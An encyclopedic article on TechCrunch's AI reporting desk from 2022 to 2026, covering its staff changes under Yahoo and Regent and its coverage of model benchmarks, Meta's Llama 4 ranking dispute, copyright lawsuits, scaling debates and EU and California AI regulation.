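# TechCrunch's AI desk: its reporters, coverage, newsletter and standing

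## TechCrunch and the people who covered AI for it, 2022 to 2026

TechCrunch is an American news site about technology companies, mostly startups. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare launched it in June 2005 through their firm Archimedes Ventures. AOL bought it in 2010 for about $25 million. Verizon acquired AOL in 2015, and in 2021 sold its media properties, including TechCrunch, to the private equity firm Apollo Global Management for $5 billion. Apollo renamed the group Yahoo Inc. In March 2025, Yahoo sold TechCrunch to Regent, another private equity firm. The trade site Marketing-Interactive reported at the time that the parties had not disclosed the price.

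TechCrunch is free to read. It makes its money from advertising, sponsorship and events, according to Waugh (2025) in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, an article for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Its main event is Disrupt, an annual conference where startups compete before judges for a $100,000 prize and investors and executives give talks. Dropbox launched there. TechCrunch also used to run Crunchbase, a directory of startups and their funding rounds, which became a separate company in 2015. Because TechCrunch earns its money from the industry it writes about, it has an obvious conflict of interest to manage. Arrington left in 2011 after critics objected to his personal investments in firms that TechCrunch covered.

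TechCrunch's AI desk is the editor and reporters whose main assignment is artificial intelligence. Kyle Wiggers, Maxwell Zeff, Devin Coldewey and Natasha Lomas wrote much of the site's AI coverage up to 2025, though not all of them worked only on AI. Russell Brandom and Rebecca Bellan took over the beat that year. Most of the dates below come from Chris Roush, whose site Talking Biz News records job changes in business journalism.

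### Wiggers, Zeff and the first AI editor

Wiggers started at TechCrunch on March 28, 2022. He had been a senior staff writer on artificial intelligence at VentureBeat, another technology news site (Roush, 2022, *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*). Before that, he worked at XDA Developers and Digital Trends, which cover consumer gadgets. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eight months after he joined TechCrunch.

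For almost three years, Wiggers's title did not mention AI. He was a senior enterprise reporter ("enterprise" means technology sold to businesses) before TechCrunch made him artificial intelligence editor. *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) dates the news to March 13, 2025. For most of the period in which AI became the biggest story in technology, TechCrunch therefore had a specialist writing about it but no editor with AI in their title.

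Zeff joined in 2024 from the technology site Gizmodo, where he had covered AI policy and content moderation. He had also written some of Bloomberg's early stories on the Silicon Valley Bank crisis, useful background for a reporter who would spend much of his time on the finances of AI companies. TechCrunch assigned him consumer news as well as AI.

TechCrunch promoted Wiggers during an unsettled few months. In January 2025, while Yahoo still owned it, TechCrunch had laid off a small number of people. Roush (2025), in *TechCrunch makes a small layoff*, relayed a Business Insider report of fewer than ten layoffs, while Marketing-Interactive, citing the same outlet, reported exactly ten. A company spokesperson said that some roles "no longer fit our evolving needs" and denied that the aim was to save money. Neither account identifies the roles that were cut, so although the dates are consistent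 with TechCrunch clearing out older posts to make room for AI, there isn't enough evidence here to connect the layoffs to the promotion.

### The sale to Regent and the loss of the European team

News of the sale broke on March 21, 2025, eight days after the notice about the AI editor. The decision to create the post was therefore made while Yahoo still owned TechCrunch, and Regent inherited it. *Why Yahoo decided to sell TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) excerpts a piece in which Connie Loizos, TechCrunch's editor in chief, explained the sale to readers. She wrote that Yahoo's other news properties were good at collecting other outlets' stories, whereas TechCrunch did original reporting. She also wrote that the deal would cause "minimal disruption" and likened it to a software update.

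Despite that assurance, Regent closed down most of the European team within about two months. Waugh put the number of jobs lost at around ten. Mike Butcher, the editor-at-large, left after 18 years, having started as the site's only employee in Europe. Ingrid Lunden, a news editor in London, had written more than 6,500 stories in 13 years, and Romain Dillet, who covered France, had written 3,500. They both left, as did Paul Sawers, a senior writer in London, and Carly Page, the senior cybersecurity reporter. The order of the departures is slightly unclear because sources differ on when Lunden left. The startup publication Sifted reported that she left in April, according to a summary in Roush (2025), *TechCrunch shuts European operations*, but Roush (2025), in *Europe editor Lunden departs TechCrunch*, reported that she was staying until May.

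Lomas's departure mattered most for AI coverage. She was a senior reporter who had covered European startups and technology policy for more than a decade. When she left, by the beginning of June, TechCrunch lost its most experienced reporter on European regulation while the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by level of risk, was still coming into force in stages. Lomas announced a new job as technology editor at Euractiv, a news outlet that specialises in EU policy, alongside freelance work. A later staff page at Resilience Media, a defence technology publication that took on several former TechCrunch people, describes her as a freelance journalist and editor, so the Euractiv job may not have lasted long.

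Regent's chairman, Michael Reinstein, who had also become TechCrunch's publisher, rejected the whole account. In an article on the site, he called reports of a withdrawal from Europe "flat-out wrong" and said TechCrunch was "doubling down" there. A week before buying TechCrunch, Regent had bought Foundry, which owns PCWorld, Macworld, InfoWorld and Tech Advisor. Reinstein argued that because Foundry had journalists across Europe, combining the two companies would give TechCrunch more reach than it had before. Dillet had said, after losing his job, that the new owners thought international coverage inessential. *TechCrunch says it's not backing out of Europe* (Roush, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Reinstein denied this.

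*Techcrunch owner says he is 'doubling down' on Europe after staff axed* (Tobitt, 2025) recorded scathing comments from former colleagues. Most of them expressed anger at how friends had been treated, but Andrii Degeler, a technology journalist, made the objection that bears on coverage. He pointed out that Foundry's titles cover narrow subjects in consumer technology, business software or the work of particular corporate departments, and he saw none with a fraction of the expertise on European startups that TechCrunch had just let go. The passages of Reinstein's article that Tobitt and Roush quoted named brands but no reporters. The objection looks even stronger for AI policy, since a magazine about Macs is unlikely to have a reporter who has followed EU policymaking for ten years.

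Trade reports of the 2025 departures do not give the month Coldewey left or whether he resigned, lost his job or moved to other work. Waugh's list of those who lost their jobs in the European cuts does not include him, and the notices of the small January layoff give no names.

### Replacing the desk in 2025

Wiggers held the title of AI editor for three months. On June 6, 2025, Roush reported in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* that Wiggers would leave the following week for a job in communications. Roush did not name the employer.

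TechCrunch advertised for a successor almost at once. The heading of the June 12 posting, Roush's *TechCrunch seeks an AI editor* (2025), refers to an editor, but the text describes a Senior AI Reporter who would "help lead" coverage and advise colleagues as a "resident AI expert". It didn't mention managing anyone. The pay was $120,000 to $150,000 a year, and the company wanted at least five years' experience, preferably in the San Francisco Bay Area.

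The duties give a fair picture of an AI reporter's work at TechCrunch. Breaking news came first, then features and analysis, and applicants had to show a record of finding scoops. The job also included appearing on camera, moderating panels and helping to plan the programme for Disrupt and for separate AI events. TechCrunch earns part of its revenue from events, so the person who reported on AI companies also helped the commercial side of the business by putting their executives on stage. Many business publications work this way, but it meant that the reporter spent some of the week on work other than reporting.

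TechCrunch first turned to its own staff for help on the AI desk. Roush reported on June 23, in *TechCrunch's Bellan moves to AI beat* (2025), that Bellan, a senior reporter, was now covering artificial intelligence. She had joined in 2021 to write about transportation, and had earlier covered social media and technology for Forbes. Bellan said she was interested in how people actually use AI, how governments regulate it and "where the hype cracks". Her focus differed from a beat built around model launches and funding rounds, and it included some of the policy coverage that Lomas had left, though from the United States.

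TechCrunch hired Brandom as AI editor from Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the rich West, where he was U.S. technology editor and wrote a weekly newsletter on the global effects of American technology companies. Before that he spent ten years at The Verge, first as a senior reporter and later on policy. The copy of the hiring notice at Talking Biz News is undated, but it appears among the site's TechCrunch items after Bellan's move and before Zeff's exit, which places the hiring between June 23 and October 31, 2025. The post was therefore vacant for at least a week or two and at most four and a half months.

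*Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity* (Roush, 2025) reported Zeff's departure on October 31, and two weeks later his new employer turned out to be Wired. *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (Roush, 2025) printed a staff memo in which executive editor Brian Barrett said that Zeff would cover the business of AI from San Francisco, starting on November 17, and that few people had delivered more scoops at such a critical time for the industry. Wired hired him to do very nearly the same job he had done at TechCrunch, which is better evidence of how a competitor rated his work than Barrett's praise, since editors always praise new hires.

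By the start of November 2025, Wiggers, Zeff and Lomas had all left in the space of about six months. Only Lomas left as part of a cut. Others left the newsroom too. Aria Alamalhodaei, who covered space and defence, departed after four years, and Karyne Levy, the deputy managing editor, became managing editor of VentureBeat, the site Wiggers had come from. TechCrunch advertised for senior writers in San Francisco during the same period, but the opening lines of those advertisements describe a versatile technology reporter and do not mention AI. It is unclear who, if anyone, took over Zeff's share of the AI beat.

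### How much of this was a response to ChatGPT

The staffing dates support perhaps half of the obvious account, which is that ChatGPT appeared, technology readers came to want only AI news, and TechCrunch built a desk to cover it.

Wiggers, Lomas and Coldewey were not hired in response to ChatGPT. TechCrunch hired Wiggers from VentureBeat's AI beat in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It probably hired him at least partly to cover AI, although his enterprise title suggests a wider brief, and the notice of his hiring describes what he covered at VentureBeat but not what TechCrunch wanted him to cover. Lomas had by then covered technology policy in Europe for roughly a decade, and she came to AI regulation through that beat. Coldewey was also a long-standing TechCrunch writer.

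Zeff's arrival in 2024 fits reasonably well with the idea that TechCrunch was reacting to ChatGPT. The AI editor's post fits less well, because TechCrunch created it more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and a newsroom reacting to a sudden event does not usually wait that long to put someone in charge. It seems more likely that people with other titles were already covering AI and that TechCrunch eventually changed a title to match the work.

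The mid-2025 appointments are weaker evidence than they seem, because both followed a departure. Brandom filled the job Wiggers had vacated, and Bellan moved within a couple of weeks of Wiggers's departure. The appointments do show that TechCrunch considered the beat worth restaffing in the same season that Regent was dismissing TechCrunch's reporters in Europe. The June advertisement called AI "the tech industry's most hot-button topic" and said several teams covered it in their work. None of the notices gives a reason for any appointment, so these conclusions rest on timing. ChatGPT probably explains why TechCrunch made AI a formal post and kept filling it, but it does not explain why TechCrunch had AI reporters in the first place.

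### The layoffs of December 2026

TechCrunch laid off staff again in the first week of December 2026. On December 2, Roush reported that Dominic-Madori Davis, a senior reporter who had covered startups and venture capital since 2022, was among them (*Davis among the TechCrunch layoffs*, 2026). He also named Theresa Loconsolo, a senior multimedia producer who had made more than 400 episodes of *Equity*, TechCrunch's main podcast, and had seen it through a change to video (*Producer Loconsolo among TechCrunch layoffs*, 2026). On December 3, Roush named Marina Temkin, who also covered venture capital and startups and had come from Venture Capital Journal and PitchBook, which sells data on private investment (*Reporter Temkin among the TechCrunch layoffs*, 2026). A headline on the site that day named an editor, Ayer, but gave no area of coverage.

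Neither Brandom nor Bellan is among those four, but this is only weak evidence that the AI desk lost no one. Such notices tend to appear when people announce their own news, as Temkin did on LinkedIn, so anyone who stayed quiet would be missing. As of December 5, no total number of cuts, reason for them, or statement from TechCrunch or Regent had surfaced.

The two reporters on the list covered venture capital, the subject that made TechCrunch's name, and losing them probably affects its AI coverage too. Temkin described her best work as breaking news of deals and explaining where investors' money was going, and in 2026 much of that money was going to AI companies. With fewer reporters covering venture capital, either the AI reporters pick up more of the funding news or TechCrunch publishes less of it.

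Business Insider cut about a quarter of its staff in the same week, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, linked the decision to AI-generated answers, which give searchers what they want without a visit to the news site. Nothing published so far ties the TechCrunch layoffs to search traffic, though the same pressure could easily be affecting TechCrunch, which also relies partly on advertising. In March 2025, Loizos named AI summaries as one of the industry's troubles but maintained that TechCrunch was regaining readers despite them. TechCrunch's private equity owner had already cut one team for its own reasons, and it may have had other reasons for these layoffs too.

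## Coverage of AI models, companies and funding

Reporters on the AI desk usually started from someone else's document, such as a company's announcement, a court filing or a set of test results. They had anywhere from an hour to several weeks to add to it, and the story's reliability depended mostly on what they added.

### Launch stories

When an AI lab (a company that develops large AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) releases a model, it publishes a post with a description, prices and a table of benchmark scores. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Labs often send journalists a draft in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Hardly anyone outside the lab has used the model by then, so the scores are nearly always the lab's own. A good reporter adds competitors' prices, some history and a note on what the lab left out.

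On December 20, 2024, TechCrunch covered OpenAI's announcement of o3 the day it was made. o3 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. TechCrunch reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark on which no other model had passed 2%, and rightly warned that the results came from OpenAI's internal tests. Four months later, Crouse (2025) cited TechCrunch for the 2% figure in the TechRepublic article *OpenAI’s o3*, though OpenAI had made the comparison itself at the launch.

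Benchmark scores sometimes change while journalists are still writing about them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Fortune (2026) compared the live post with the draft it had received in advance. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment for itself, had risen from 98.6% to 99.99%. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in one afternoon and was 83% the next day. OpenAI called such adjustments normal.

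The software around the model affected the score much more than those edits did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard software, which kept only the notes the model saved. A reporter on deadline with only a table of scores would have had little reason to ask about the software.

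### Checking the o3 score

Wiggers, by then AI editor, returned to the FrontierMath figure on April 20, 2025, in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*. OpenAI had just released o3 to the public, and on April 18 Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, published its own test of the released model. Epoch's score was about 10%, compared with OpenAI's figure of more than 25%.

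FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits its answer as a short piece of code and a program marks it, so lenient grading can't explain the difference between the two figures.

One likely cause is computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to the technology site Dataconomy (Gülen, 2025). Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering a question, rather than during training. Using more of it lets the model try more approaches but costs more.

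Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's tests and could only suggest explanations. The possible explanations in its technical notes, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, were greater test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and a different selection of problems. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

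The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45, while a tenth of 290 is 29. If the later set includes most of the early one, as it probably does, adding harder problems would lower the percentage solved but not the number. A difference in compute is a more plausible explanation. Epoch's notes show that in November 2025 it raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching the limit. The gap was also not unique to o3. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, quotes Epoch giving much the same explanations for a shortfall in its results for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

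OpenAI replied that there was another cause, as the public had received a different model. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, so its scores might differ from those of the December version, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, using its own reasoning tests, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the preview.

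Wiggers did not accuse OpenAI of lying. He presumably chose the word "implied" because the chart OpenAI published in December included a lower score, close to Epoch's, beside the one that made the headlines. He also pointed out that the shortfall mattered less in practice than it sounded, because OpenAI's cheaper o4-mini already beat o3 on the same benchmark. Crouse put the best score in Epoch's results at between 15% and 19%.

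All the material for the story was public. Wiggers compared Epoch's result with Chen's remark from four months earlier and looked for reasons why they differed. This is a modest kind of reporting, but it isn't possible on launch day, when there is no second number to compare.

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, as Wiggers had covered in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and could see the solutions to all but a reserved set. That is a reason for caution about any OpenAI model's high score. But this access does not obviously explain the gap, since OpenAI also had it when it built the model that scored 10%.

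Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores have since approached 100%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 94% by September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

### Llama 4

Two weeks before the o3 story, Wiggers had published a simpler check on a company's claims. Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and said that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to that site vote between two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the votes produce a chess-style rating. Maverick rated above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

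On April 6, in *Meta's benchmarks for its new AI models are a bit misleading*, Wiggers reported that the version of Maverick on LMArena differed from the one developers could download. Meta had entered an unreleased "experimental chat version", so developers who chose Maverick for its ranking would have got a different model. Meta had disclosed this in the small print of its announcement. AI researchers had also noticed that the two versions differed, with the LMArena one writing longer answers and using many emojis.

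Other outlets soon covered the story. The blog post *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes The Verge acknowledging that TechCrunch was first to report the experimental version. Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* cited Kylie Robison of The Verge on how the suspicions arose.

Meta told TechCrunch that it experiments with many custom variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their rules. They also ranked the downloadable Maverick, and Wiggers reported on April 11 that it had placed below several rivals, some of them months old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

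The o3 discrepancy has several innocent explanations, but it is harder to find one for Llama 4. Wiggers's headline seems mild compared with what Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times when he left the company. According to The Decoder, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Explainers

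For an explainer, a reporter takes a term that keeps turning up in the news, reads some research, interviews a few people who work on the subject and tries to explain what the term means and why it matters. Wiggers's *Tokens are a big reason today's generative AI falls short* (July 6, 2024) is a good example because it explains a mechanism and then uses it to account for failures that readers may have seen.

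Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Wiggers described the problems this causes. The software that splits the text may treat "380" as one token but split "381" into "38" and "1", which hides the relation between neighbouring numbers and makes arithmetic harder. A model that receives a word as one token has no direct access to its letters, so it struggles with anagrams. Many languages other than English need more tokens for the same content, and since companies often charge by the token, their speakers can pay more for a worse service. Wiggers ended with experimental models that process raw bytes instead of tokens.

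*What are AI 'world models,' and why do they matter?* (December 14, 2024) covered a vaguer idea. A world model is a system that learns an internal picture of how its surroundings behave so that it can predict the results of an action. In one of Wiggers's examples, a batter swings before there is time to think because the brain has already predicted where the ball will go. World models were in the news because investors had put $230 million into World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build them. Wiggers included LeCun's view that the kind of world models LeCun had in mind were at least a decade away.

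Explainers depend heavily on whichever sources the reporter calls. This did little harm for tokens, since anyone can run the software and see how it divides a word. It was a bigger problem for world models, because several of the people best placed to explain them had companies to promote, and LeCun had long argued for the approach. Readers had little way to tell a technical judgement from a sales pitch.

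### Court filings

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement in a federal court in California over its use of their books to train its Llama models. Meta had to hand over internal documents as part of the lawsuit, and when the judge refused its request to keep much of this material secret, reporters could read messages between its employees.

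In *Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's Llama team the OK to train on copyrighted works, filing claims* (January 9, 2025), Wiggers covered a lawsuit by authors against Meta. Their lawyers alleged that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved training on LibGen, an online library of pirated books, despite concerns among his staff, and that an engineer had written a program to strip copyright notices from the books. For *Court filings show Meta staffers discussed using copyrighted content for AI training* (February 21, 2025), Wiggers drew on work chats in which employees discussed using books they had no licence for. Zeff had reported in January on messages from the same case in which Meta's executives fixated on beating OpenAI's GPT-4.

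Documents like these are much better evidence than a launch post because their writers were not addressing the public, but lawyers choose the extracts. Wiggers put "filing claims" in his January headline and explained that the allegations were the plaintiffs', which is about as much as a reporter can do without the full record.

Despite the documents, the authors lost. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying without permission. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had failed to show harm to the market for their books. Someone who had followed only the stories about the filings could easily have expected the authors to win.

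### The report on scaling

On November 20, 2024, Zeff published *Current AI scaling laws are showing diminishing returns, forcing AI labs to change course*. Scaling laws are observed patterns in how a model improves by a roughly predictable amount when its developers train it with more data and computing power. Labs had relied on them for about five years, mainly in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

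Other outlets had already reported problems with new models. eWeek summarised accounts that Google's Gemini had not improved as hoped, that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus and that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed little gain in coding. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws were not physical laws. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling approach, included both remarks in an essay that Fortune (2025) published the following February. Zeff added interviews with investors, founders and executives, and a forecast that labs would spend more on test-time compute.

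That forecast held up very well. OpenAI announced o3 a month later, and its 25% score on FrontierMath came from this kind of spending. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the benchmark rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% by the end of 2025. Marcus was wrong when he told Time "it seems like we are stuck".

The first half of Zeff's headline has proved less accurate. Todd lists pretraining, test-time compute, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and agent scaffolding as four drivers of progress that have all kept working. OpenAI partly credits pretraining for GPT-6 Astra. Zeff accurately reported what well-placed people believed in November 2024, but their evidence was a handful of disappointing models, and some of those people had a new method to sell. He avoided the worst mistake of that season, which was to write that progress had hit a wall, and wrote about a change of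 method instead.

### Funding stories and the $100 million lists

A funding story generally starts with an announcement from a startup or a tip from an investor. The reporter adds the company's valuation, earlier funding rounds and competitors. The central claim is hard to check because private companies in the United States do not have to publish accounts, and the people who know the terms of a deal usually want it to look good.

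Rebecca Szkutak, who covered venture capital and was not on the AI desk, combined many such stories in a list, published on December 20, 2024, of the 49 American AI startups that had raised at least $100 million that year. TechCrunch continued the series, listing 55 companies for all of 2025 and 17 for 2026 by February 17, more than twice the previous year's pace.

The lists are a handy record of who raised money and when, but a crude measure of the boom. OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 counts as one entry, as does a company that raised $100 million. A rise from 49 to 55 is therefore almost no guide to how much more money went into AI. The editors also have to decide what counts as an AI startup, which gets harder every year as more software companies describe themselves that way.

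### Models and companies in 2026

Brandom's *AI models are starting to crack high-level math problems* (January 14, 2026) began with Neel Somani, a software engineer who gave an open problem to an OpenAI model and got a full proof 15 minutes later. The problem was one of more than a thousand that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Since Christmas, the website that tracks them had moved 15 from "open" to "solved", 11 of them with credit to AI. Brandom also gave the mathematician Terence Tao's more cautious count, which separated new work by AI from cases where it had found and built on older research. The headline's "starting to" was accurate in January, but by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of more important open problems.

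In *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI, and they're building a model to prove it* (January 22, 2026), Bellan interviewed the founders of Humans&, a three-month-old startup that had just raised $480 million and whose staff had come from Anthropic, xAI, Google and other labs. The company planned a model that would help groups of people work together. It had no product yet, so Bellan could only report the founders' plans, press them for details and name the established companies they would have to compete with.

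Two days later, in *A new test for AI labs: Are you even trying to make money?*, Brandom proposed a five-level scale of commercial ambition, from labs that show no interest in revenue to those already earning millions of dollars a day. He placed Humans& at level three, for companies with promising product ideas but few specifics. The scale is partly a joke and rests on his own judgement, but it addresses a problem that the funding lists omit. By 2026 a new lab could raise hundreds of millions of dollars without saying what it intended to sell.

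## Coverage of AI safety and regulation

Stories on safety and law started mostly from regulators' orders, draft bills and the AI labs' reports on their own tests. Lomas covered the European regulators, and Zeff covered California and the wider argument over how dangerous AI is.

### Lomas and the European regulators

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, which effectively blocked ChatGPT there. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It also opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had processed data unlawfully and failed to check users' ages, according to EPIC's *Italy Bans ChatGPT and Begins Investigating Potential GDPR Violations by OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI had 20 days to respond or face a fine.

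The Associated Press report, which PBS ran as *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023), opened with a recent data breach at OpenAI. Lomas focused on the legal claims in *Italy orders ChatGPT blocked citing data protection concerns* (March 31, 2023). The order alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. InsideHook's *Italy Temporarily Bans ChatGPT (and Other Countries May Follow)* quoted her as saying that OpenAI did not appear to have told people it was reusing their data. The order also treated ChatGPT's false statements about people as a breach of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

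Lomas added a point about jurisdiction that a general reporter would probably have missed. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base normally leads a case, and for American technology companies that country is often Ireland. OpenAI had no legal entity in the EU at the time, so any member state's regulator could act against it. Nine months later, she reported in *OpenAI moves to shrink regulatory risk in EU around data privacy* that the company was shifting responsibility for European users to an Irish subsidiary.

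OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, 2023, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Whether the training itself was lawful remained unresolved after the ban ended, so Lomas had chosen the right part of the order to explain.

She followed the accuracy problem through complaints from noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna. In April 2024, the group complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error, only block certain answers. In March 2025, she covered a much worse case, in which ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. It had mixed this false story with true details about his family and home town. OpenAI relied on a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes,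 but noyb's lawyers argued that a disclaimer does not remove the legal duty to be accurate. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story about Holmen.

The EU AI Act was harder to cover because the European Parliament and national governments made its most important decisions in closed negotiations. In late 2023 they disagreed about whether to regulate large general-purpose models directly. France, Germany and Italy feared that binding rules would hold back European companies such as the French lab Mistral. Supporters of the rules in the Parliament replied that if the law covered only finished applications, small firms building on a model would be responsible for faults that only its developer could fix.

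Lomas reported the outcome in *EU lawmakers bag late night deal on 'global first' AI rules* (December 2023). The compromise required transparency from developers of general-purpose models and imposed stricter duties on the most powerful ones. The negotiators had not released a final text, so she relied on their statements and a press conference, and after three days of bargaining they wanted to present the result as a success. Her account of the deal was therefore more provisional than her account of the Italian order.

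### Zeff and SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test them for the ability to help cause mass casualties or very costly cyberattacks, publish a safety plan and be able to shut a model down.

Zeff's main explainer was *California AI bill SB 1047 aims to prevent AI disasters, but Silicon Valley warns it will cause one* (August 2024). On August 15, he reported the bill's amendments in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote, taking advice from Anthropic*. The amendments stopped the state attorney general from suing a company for negligent safety practices before a disaster had happened, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". In *California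 awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, Andrews credited TechCrunch with reporting the link between Anthropic's suggestions and the changes.

Wiener said the bill turned into law what the largest companies had already promised to do voluntarily. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, supported it. Bengio argued that society doesn't let drug or aircraft companies judge the safety of their own products and should not make an exception for AI. When OpenAI said that safety was a matter for the federal government, Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act but pointed out that it had not. Anthropic told the governor that complying with the amended bill looked feasible and that preventing catastrophic misuse justified the burden.

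Opponents of SB 1047 included Meta, OpenAI, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill required developers to meet safety standards that did not yet exist, so officials and courts would have to invent them. He also thought the bill would make releasing an advanced open model (one that anyone can download and modify) very risky, because the developer might be liable for what other people did with it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a briefing from the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that the rules favoured large companies over startups.

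Much of the disagreement was over when a government should act. Ball accepted that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest responses, but he did not think there was enough evidence of that danger in 2024. Supporters thought that clear evidence could come only once a disaster had happened. Zeff's explainer seems to have treated this dispute fairly, since Ball, who had called the bill an effort to "strangle AI", sent his own readers to TechCrunch for a summary of the debate. The Columbia Journalism Review drew on TechCrunch for the bill's purpose, Wiener's defence of the amendments, and a startup founder's argument that the law should punish people who misuse models and not the labs that develop them.

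Some of the opposition was misleading. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. An earlier version of the bill required companies to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explained that perjury in California means wilfully stating something false, so an honest mistake would not count. The amendments removed the perjury provision.

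Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for a different reason. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to regulating models by their cost and size, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous and the public might get a false sense of security. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

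### SB 53 and the attacks on safety groups

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of what had alarmed the industry. It required large developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns. Zeff had already covered the kind of gap the bill was meant to close. In April 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and no law required the company to publish a system card.

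*Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* (September 8, 2025) reported arguments for and against the bill. Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could violate the US Constitution by regulating business beyond the state's borders, and OpenAI had warned Newsom against rules that might drive startups out of California. Zeff also reported that Ball much preferred SB 53 to its predecessor and praised its drafters' restraint. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill.

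Zeff returned to the conflict in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (October 17, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would benefit it and hurt startups. The same week, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the nonprofits and whether they were coordinating with Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Encode, a youth-led policy group that supported SB 53, received one of the subpoenas.

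Several nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Brendan Steinhauser, who ran the Alliance for Secure AI, told him that OpenAI meant to silence its critics and pointed out that many safety advocates were also critical of Musk's own AI company. Zeff also found dissent inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, had publicly said of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

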